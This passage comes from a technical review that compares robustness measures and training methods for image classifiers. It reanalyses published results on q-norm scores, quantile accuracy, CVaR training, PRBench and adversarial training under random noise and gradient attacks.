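The scores rise at a much smaller q than in the log-linear example, where the score was still below twice the clean loss at q = 100. In that example the attacker changed the log of the loss by only 10. To raise the loss on a correctly classified image to 18, an attacker has to shift the margin by about 18 or more, and a more sensitive network's score rises at a smaller q.

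### Rotations and crops

For flips, rotations, scalings and crops, Rice and colleagues compared only two CIFAR-10 networks, one with standard training and one trained on randomly transformed images. They used the first 1,000 test images and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Training | Estimator | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Largest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
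| Standard | Plain | 0.450 | 2.268 | 3.687 | 3.865 | |
| Standard | Path | 0.444 | 2.450 | 4.636 | 4.889 | 5.625 |
| Augmentation | Plain | 0.191 | 0.800 | 1.246 | 1.300 | |
| Augmentation | Path | 0.186 | 0.879 | 1.615 | 1.711 | 2.021 |

The ranking of the two networks does not change with q under either estimator. With path sampling, the score for standard training is 2.4 times the other network's at q = 1 and 2.9 times at q = 100. This is weak evidence about whether rankings depend on q in general, because the test did not include adversarial training, the only defense whose rank changed under pixel noise.

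The scores approach the worst case much faster than under pixel noise, as one would expect with so few parameters. Between q = 1 and q = 10, the path-sampling score for standard training rises by a factor of 5.5, compared with 1.9 for pixel noise. At q = 1,000 it reaches 87% of the largest loss found. Rice and colleagues conclude that the estimator can capture the entire spectrum of robustness even without gradients. But the last column averages the largest loss that the random walk found for each image, rather than the result of a separate attack, so a damaging transformation that the walk never reached would be missing from both the score and the largest loss. A dense grid over the rotations, scalings and crops would be a better check.

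### Training on q-norm estimates

Training can also minimize an estimate of the q-norm score instead of the mean loss. Rice and colleagues trained six MNIST networks this way. Three used plain sampling with 50 draws per image, and three used path sampling with 25 values of t and two leapfrog steps at each, for the same number of iterations. The table gives the networks' scores, estimated by path sampling with the same settings as in the first MNIST comparison.

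| Trained on | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, q = 10 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.412 | 1.336 | 3.722 |
| Plain sampling, q = 100 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.388 | 1.261 | 3.492 |
| Plain sampling, q = 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.390 | 1.268 | 3.488 |
| Path sampling, q = 10 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.467 | 1.307 | 5.012 |
| Path sampling, q = 100 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.304 | 0.816 | 2.613 |
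| Path sampling, q = 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.684 | 1.646 |

The network trained by path sampling at q = 1,000 has the lowest score of the six at every q and the lowest loss under attack. So the best q for training need not be the q used for scoring. Noise augmentation is another example. It minimizes the mean loss directly, yet its mean loss on test images is 0.032, which is practically tied with one of these networks at 0.031 and higher than the rest.

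 The difference may come from better generalization with harder training perturbations, or simply from different training settings.

The plain-sampling networks trained at q = 100 and q = 1,000 are nearly identical because they had practically the same training objective. With 50 draws, the estimates at these two settings differ by less than 4%.

Networks trained with path sampling beat those trained with plain sampling at q = 100 and q = 1,000, when each pair is scored at the q used for training. Of the two networks trained at q = 10, the one trained with path sampling did worse on every measure except the score at q = 1,000, where the two are close. Two leapfrog steps per value of t probably left the chain near ordinary noise, and the geometric mean of ordinary losses gives a rare large loss even less weight than the plain mean does.

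The choice of estimator also affects this comparison. The network trained by path sampling at q = 100 looks slightly worse than its plain-sampling counterpart when both are scored by plain sampling at that q (0.099 against 0.093), but clearly better when they are scored by path sampling (0.304 against 0.388). PGD gives the same order as path sampling, with losses of 2.613 and 3.492, which is evidence against the network having merely learned to evade the sampler used in its training.

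None of the six matches adversarial training at large q. The adversarially trained network ranks eighth of the nine MNIST networks at q = 1, second at q = 10 and first at q = 100, where its score of 0.101 is less than half that of the best network trained on q-norm estimates. Training against PGD therefore gives a lower score at q = 100 than training on the score itself, at least with this few samples per image.

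Rice and colleagues also tried this kind of training on CIFAR-10 and found it promising, but harder because a reasonable estimate takes many samples.

### Later measurements

Few researchers have measured q-norm scores since. Wang and colleagues computed them for a ResNet18 on three datasets, for comparison with their own measure. The benchmark *PRBench* instead compares training methods by the probability of a correct prediction under random perturbations.

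| Dataset | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

The paper normalizes the scores by "the standard loss" without defining it. This is probably not the loss on clean images, because that would mean random noise cut the loss on CIFAR-10 by 82%. The relative growth along each row is still informative, because dividing the whole row by a constant doesn't change it.

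From q = 100 to q = 1,000, the scores in all three rows grow by about 6%, almost exactly the maximum possible for plain sampling with 500 draws. In the 2021 experiments, the path-sampling score of the standard CIFAR-10 network grew by 84%. The new scores therefore probably come from plain sampling and understate the true scores at large q. They would also level off if they were already close to the worst case, but that would be surprising for independent pixel noise in thousands of dimensions. The table also contains only one network per dataset and no competing defenses, so it gives no ranking.

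### How far the 2021 rankings carry over

The evidence on rankings still comes from nine MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks under pixel noise, plus two under transformations. The pixel-noise tables don't report the spread over repeated training runs. Retraining could easily reverse differences such as 0.024 against 0.025, but probably not 0.743 against 1.490. For any set of networks, the order must change at some q if the mean and the worst case rank them differently, but the q at which it changes depends on the networks.

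The location may also depend on how confident the networks are, because the tables report only cross-entropy, not error rates. Rescaling the logits could reorder the CIFAR-10 networks at q = 10, where their scores lie between 0.546 and 0.841. It would not change which network has the lowest loss under attack, because even with logits near zero the other two would have a loss of about 2.3, well above the leader's 1.411.

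The size of the box also matters, and the 2021 experiments used only one size per dataset. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, examined how perturbation size affects rankings by accuracy under AutoAttack, which are worst-case rankings and don't involve q. Changing the size from the usual reference value changed the rank of nearly every defense. On CIFAR-10, 17 defenses moved by at least five places when the perturbation set was a round ball, and on ImageNet all ten models moved by at least two places when it was a box.

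With the q-norm, a larger q can partly offset a smaller box. In the log-linear example, as long as the score is far from the worst case, its logarithm rises in proportion to q × ε², so halving ε means q must be four times as large to give the same score. If the CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly, adversarial training would overtake noise augmentation at a q between about 60 and 160 for ε = 0.015, instead of between 15 and 40.

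## Rankings by quantile accuracy and failure probability

Q-norm rankings use cross-entropy, so they partly depend on how confident each network is. Quantile accuracy and the average failure probability depend only on whether the predicted label is right, and researchers have used them to compare many more training methods. Robey and colleagues introduced quantile accuracy in 2022, along with a method that trains on CVaR.

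### The 2022 comparison

CVaR training draws 20 random perturbations of each training image. It then takes a few gradient steps on the minimization formula to find a threshold for that image, and updates the network using only the losses above the threshold.

The table shows results for ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise in a box of ε = 8/255 and 100 draws per test image. DALE is an earlier form of adversarial training from the same group.

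| Training | Clean | PGD attack | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 84.20% | 79.17% |
| Noise augmentation | 94.21% | 1.08% | 86.35% | 84.15% | 79.19% |
| Tilted mean | 93.19% | 8.93% | 84.42% | 82.11% | 76.46% |
| q-norm | 85.07% | 3.24% | 79.50% | 77.96% | 74.76% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.90% | 82.32% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 50.02% | 83.77% | 83.53% | 82.90% |
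| CVaR | 93.82% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 90.63% | 88.55% |

Standard training gives higher quantile accuracy than PGD training at ρ = 0.05 and lower at ρ = 0.01. By interpolation, the ranking changes at a ρ of about 0.03 or 0.04. The standard network is ten points more accurate on clean images, but its quantile accuracy at ρ = 0.01 is 15 points below its clean accuracy, compared with a drop of two points for the PGD-trained network.

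CVaR training ranks first at all three settings when the perturbations come from noise. At ρ = 0.01 it is 5.65 points ahead of DALE, the next best method (reported as "more than six" in the paper's text). Under attack, the same network ranks last, with 0.71% accuracy.

On the other two datasets, the order of standard and PGD training does not change with ρ. On SVHN, standard training scores higher at every ρ (89.42% against 83.82% at ρ = 0.01). On MNIST, PGD training scores higher than standard training at every ρ, and at ρ = 0.01 it is 0.2 points behind CVaR training (98.34% against 98.54%). Under attack, the PGD-trained MNIST network scores 94.45% and the CVaR-trained one 26.03%.

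Robey and colleagues also scored the networks by the CVaR of the cross-entropy at a tail mass of 0.05. CVaR training had the lowest score on all three datasets, though the chart doesn't give exact values. This score puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, because CVaR is never below the mean loss and adversarially trained networks tend to have a high loss on ordinary perturbations. The 2021 q-norm results for CIFAR-10 give a rough idea of the effect. The mean loss over the worst share ρ is at most S(q) × ρ^(−1/q), so at ρ = 0.05 the noise-augmented network, which scored 0.546 at q = 10, had a CVaR of at most 0.74. The adversarially trained network had a CVaR of at least 0.733, its mean loss. Noise augmentation was therefore at worst practically tied with adversarial training, and probably ahead of it.

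### How much of the gain came from CVaR

In the 2022 table, the noise augmentation network scored oddly low. It was trained on exactly the noise used in the test, but its average accuracy under that noise was 91.15%, slightly below the 91.31% of standard training. CVaR training reached 93.77%.

The choice of training tail mass makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Robey and colleagues chose it by cross-validation from eight values between 0.01 and 4, and noticed that larger values tended to give higher quantile accuracy. They suggest that training may be unstable at small values. But a tail mass above 1 cannot be a share of perturbations, so the method is no longer CVaR training. At a tail mass of 4, each step of size 1 lowers the threshold by at least 0.75. After ten steps, the threshold will normally be below zero, so every loss will be above it. The network then trains on the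 mean loss over the 20 perturbations, with the gradient divided by 4.

That is noise augmentation with more draws and smaller steps. The paper does not report which tail mass cross-validation selected for the table, so CVaR may have contributed little to the 88.55%. The noise augmentation baseline may have done poorly simply because of how that network was trained. Results from a later benchmark suggest the same.

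### PRBench and the misclassified images

*PRBench*, from November 2025, covers 229 trained networks, seven datasets and ten architectures. It concludes that adversarial training generally beats methods designed for random noise, even when the test uses random noise.

The benchmark leaves out images that a network misclassifies before perturbation, and describes the earlier practice of including them as a potential inconsistency. Leaving them out is defensible here because clean accuracy is reported in its own column. But a user has to rely on the network for all images, without knowing which ones it gets wrong.

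The next table shows the published scores for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 multiplied by clean accuracy, so that misclassified images count as failures. It also includes the 2022 results for the same architecture, box and ρ.

| Training | Correctly classified images, ρ = 0.01 | Clean accuracy | All images, ρ = 0.01 | 2022 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise augmentation | 94.9% | 94.2% | 89.4% | 79.2% |
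| KL-PGD | 98.1% | 87.6% | 85.9% | |
| Standard | 89.8% | 94.9% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| AT-PR | 98.2% | 86.4% | 84.8% | |
| CVaR | 92.6% | 89.9% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| PGD | 98.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| TRADES | 98.2% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 78.7% |
| MART | 98.0% | 82.3% | 80.6% | 79.6% |
| CLP | 97.9% | 81.5% | 79.7% | |
| ALP | 97.9% | 74.0% | 72.4% | |

TRADES, MART, CLP and ALP are variants of adversarial training that penalize differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. KL-PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, as TRADES does, then trains on the ordinary cross-entropy at that perturbation. AT-PR is a form of adversarial training aimed at random noise.

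Among standard training, noise augmentation, CVaR and PGD, PGD training falls from first place to last when the ranking includes all images, and standard training rises from last to second. Across the whole table the reversal is only partial, because KL-PGD and AT-PR stay in the upper half. ALP's published score is almost as good as PGD training's, but ALP reliably handles ten percentage points fewer of the images.

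The error from using 100 draws per image is unlikely to explain the reversal. It lets some images with a failure probability just above 1% pass, which probably helps standard training most. But the standard network's results at ρ = 0.01 and 0.05 differ by only 3.5% of all images, and most of those with failure probabilities well above 1% would fail the test anyway.

The benchmark is inconsistent about excluding misclassified images. For PGD training at the smallest box, it reports an 11.4-point gap between average robustness on training and test images. That network scores 99.63% on correctly classified test images, so its score on training images would have to be 111%. The gap makes sense only if misclassified images count as failures, which makes the test score 83.5% and the training score about 95%.

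The last two columns show that the choice of images explains only part of the disagreement between the two papers. PGD training gets practically the same result in both, but noise augmentation is ten points higher in *PRBench* and standard training six points higher. At ρ = 0.01, standard training therefore scores below PGD training in 2022 and above it in 2025, although both columns count misclassified images as failures. The 2022 method ignores the clean prediction, but this rarely matters on CIFAR-10. Details of training evidently matter as much as the differences between some of these methods. With only one random draw per training image, the benchmark's noise augmentation slightly exceeds the 88.55% that CVaR training achieved in 2022.

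### Larger boxes

All these networks were trained with perturbations of at most 8/255, or about 0.03. *PRBench* also tests them with noise up to four times as large. The next table gives the average share of all images classified correctly under uniform noise, again after multiplying by clean accuracy.

| Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
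| Uniform noise augmentation | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise augmentation | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

PGD training overtakes standard and CVaR training at a noise level between 0.03 and 0.08, and uniform noise augmentation between 0.08 and 0.10. Its accuracy falls by only four points over the whole range. Adversarial training therefore has an advantage under noise much stronger than the training noise, and this advantage does not depend on which images are counted.

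But someone who expects noise of 0.10 would train on noise of that size. The Gaussian row suggests this would help a great deal. The Gaussian network trained on somewhat stronger noise than the uniform one, and it stays ahead of PGD training up to 0.10 and ties with it at 0.12. The stronger noise reduced clean accuracy by less than a percentage point.

The result also depends on the architecture. The benchmark includes five pretrained transformers, and on four of them uniform noise augmentation still beats PGD training at 0.12. On the largest, noise augmentation gets 89.1% of all images right, compared with 86.7% for standard training and 85.6% for PGD training. These transformers are much less sensitive to noise to begin with, so adversarial training helps them less, and it still reduces clean accuracy by about ten points.

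### Gaussian and Laplace noise

*PRBench* repeats the test with Gaussian and Laplace noise, and compares PGD training with augmentation by the same kind of noise. PGD training has the highest published score in every case. But when all images count, augmentation leads at 0.03 and 0.08 under both kinds of noise, and PGD training leads at 0.10 and 0.12. Under Gaussian noise, augmentation gets 86.1% at 0.08 and PGD training gets 81.1%, while at 0.10 augmentation gets 77.9% and PGD training gets 79.2%.

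The three kinds of noise are less diverse than they sound, although the benchmark presents these results as evidence that adversarial training works under diverse noise. Suppose that the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation equal to the size of the box, and that any value outside the box is clipped to its edge. After clipping, the standard deviation is 0.72 times the size of the box, compared with 0.58 for uniform noise. By the same central-limit argument as for linear classifiers, Gaussian noise at 0.08 should then do about as much damage as uniform noise at 0.10. The published scores fit this prediction closely.

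| Training | Gaussian noise, 0.08 | Uniform noise, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.88% | 61.65% |
| Uniform noise augmentation | 82.46% | 82.32% |
| Gaussian noise augmentation | 92.23% | 92.14% |
| PGD | 96.68% | 96.59% |

Laplace noise treated the same way has a standard deviation of 0.73 times the size of the box, and its scores are within about a point of the Gaussian ones at 0.08. In effect, the benchmark tests one kind of noise, independent from pixel to pixel, at different strengths.

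Noise with more structure can give a different ranking, as the damaging distributions learned by Wang and colleagues did for standard and adversarial training.

### A network that resists only one attack

The benchmark's CVaR-trained ResNet18 seems to have gained some resistance to attackers as well.

| Training | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
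| CVaR | 41.79% | 33.45% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 50.86% | 49.46% | 49.18% | 46.34% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows gradients, but it uses the margin between the logits instead of the cross-entropy. It succeeds on every image, so damaging perturbations exist for all of them and PGD fails to find many. The eight-point drop between 10 and 20 steps already suggested this, since the PGD-trained network lost little more than one point. CVaR training probably made the cross-entropy gradients too weak or misleading for PGD to follow, though the benchmark does not test this explanation.

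The later network shows that CVaR training can raise accuracy under PGD without giving any protection against a better attack. This weakens the 2022 claim by Robey and colleagues that their method spans the range from the average to the worst case. Their evidence was that lowering the training tail mass raised accuracy under attack and reduced clean accuracy, but the attack they used was PGD.

It also affects the benchmark's overall ranking, a sum of seven measures that puts adversarial training first. The sum uses PGD with 20 steps to measure resistance to attack, so the CVaR-trained network gets credit for its 33%. It also includes two scores for random noise, both computed only on correctly classified images.

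Estimates from random noise don't have this problem, because they don't use gradients. The CVaR-trained network's scores under noise remain valid.

### Adversarial training aimed at random noise

An ordinary attack looks for the highest loss, which may occur in a region so small that random noise would almost never land in it. AT-PR, the method Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, instead trains on the damaging perturbation surrounded by the largest region of errors. To find it, AT-PR runs PGD from several random starts, then searches for the decision boundary around each damaging perturbation. Removing a large region of errors should lower the failure probability more than removing a small one. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, likewise proposes a new min-max problem as the theoretical basis for adversarial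 training against random noise.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that, across 38 models, AT-PR brings larger gains under random noise than ordinary adversarial training does. In *PRBench*, which several of them also wrote, AT-PR has the best published score at all four box sizes. It scores higher than PGD training by 2.5 points on clean images and by 2.8 on all images under uniform noise of 0.10, but 2.3 points lower under AutoAttack. KL-PGD does slightly better than AT-PR on all three measures, and it trains in 27 seconds per epoch, compared with 160 for AT-PR.

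In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues retested AT-PR and found no such advantage. They also proposed their own method, probabilistic adversarial training. The table gives their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, under noise of scale 0.1 and 0.2 and a PGD attack of 8/255. The published noise scores exceed the clean accuracy by up to 16 points, so they must leave out misclassified images. The last two columns multiply these scores by clean accuracy.

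| Training | Clean | PGD attack | Noise 0.1, published | Noise 0.2, published | Noise 0.1, all images | Noise 0.2, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| CLP | 83.2% | 44.1% | 95.4% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 65.6% |
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 63.2% |
| AT-PR | 80.3% | 40.6% | 95.3% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 62.8% |
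| MART | 78.6% | 51.3% | 94.3% | 78.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% |

Probabilistic adversarial training has the best published noise scores, but under attack it is 19 points behind MART. When all images count, CLP is slightly ahead at 0.1 and the new method is ahead at 0.2. The same is true of the paper's other three network and dataset combinations, where the new method leads CLP by 1.6 to 3.4 points at 0.2.

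Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that a prediction survives Gaussian noise, and propose to train by raising this bound. Apart from constants, the bound is the negative of the mean loss under the noise, so raising it is the same as training with noise augmentation. Their comparison doesn't include a noise-augmented network.

In practice, the method starts from a random image and takes 100 steps that raise the loss while pulling the image back toward the original, with a little noise at each step. With a step size of 0.3, sampling from the distribution in the theory would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 per step, but the experiments use 0.001. With so little noise, the procedure is essentially a gradient attack with a penalty on distance, which would explain why the network withstands PGD on a third of the images while noise-augmented networks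 withstand it on almost none.

The paper attributes part of the gain to a weight, e^(−0.001 × loss), that reduces the influence of extreme losses. An image with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of zero, yet removing the weight lowered one published score at noise 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98%. Such a small change in the weights can hardly have a consistent effect of three points, so the difference more likely comes from chance variation between training runs. If so, several of the method's leads over its competitors are too small to be good evidence that it performs better.

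### Is robustness to noise free?

*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training generally also provides robustness to random noise. It offers the "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate methods to achieve this robustness.

Adversarial training makes correct predictions survive random noise better, even though the network never trains on it. The reason is visible in the linear example, where the attacker's change was 96 times the standard deviation of the random one. A network that withstands the attack therefore fails on less than 1% of random perturbations even in a box about 40 times as wide. But a network that fails on 1% of random perturbations is only safe from attacks in a box about a fortieth as wide, which is consistent with noise-augmented networks' 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

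But in the benchmark's ResNet18 results, adversarial training with PGD reduces clean accuracy by 11 points and takes 30 seconds per epoch, compared with 3 for standard training or noise augmentation. At the noise level used in training, the drop in clean accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness, so the network gets 83.5% of images right under noise, compared with 92.6% for one with standard training.

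The comparisons with CVaR training and AT-PR support the hypothesis better than the comparison with noise augmentation does. CVaR training takes twice as long as PGD training and does worse than plain noise augmentation at every box size. KL-PGD matches or beats AT-PR in a sixth of the time. Noise augmentation, however, is the simplest of the methods designed for noise, and in the benchmark's data it is the best choice for pixel noise of a known strength. Someone who also faces attackers could choose KL-PGD. It classifies 87.2% of all images correctly under noise of 0.03, compared with 93.3% for noise augmentation, but it classifies 44.8% correctly under AutoAttack, where noise augmentation gets none right.
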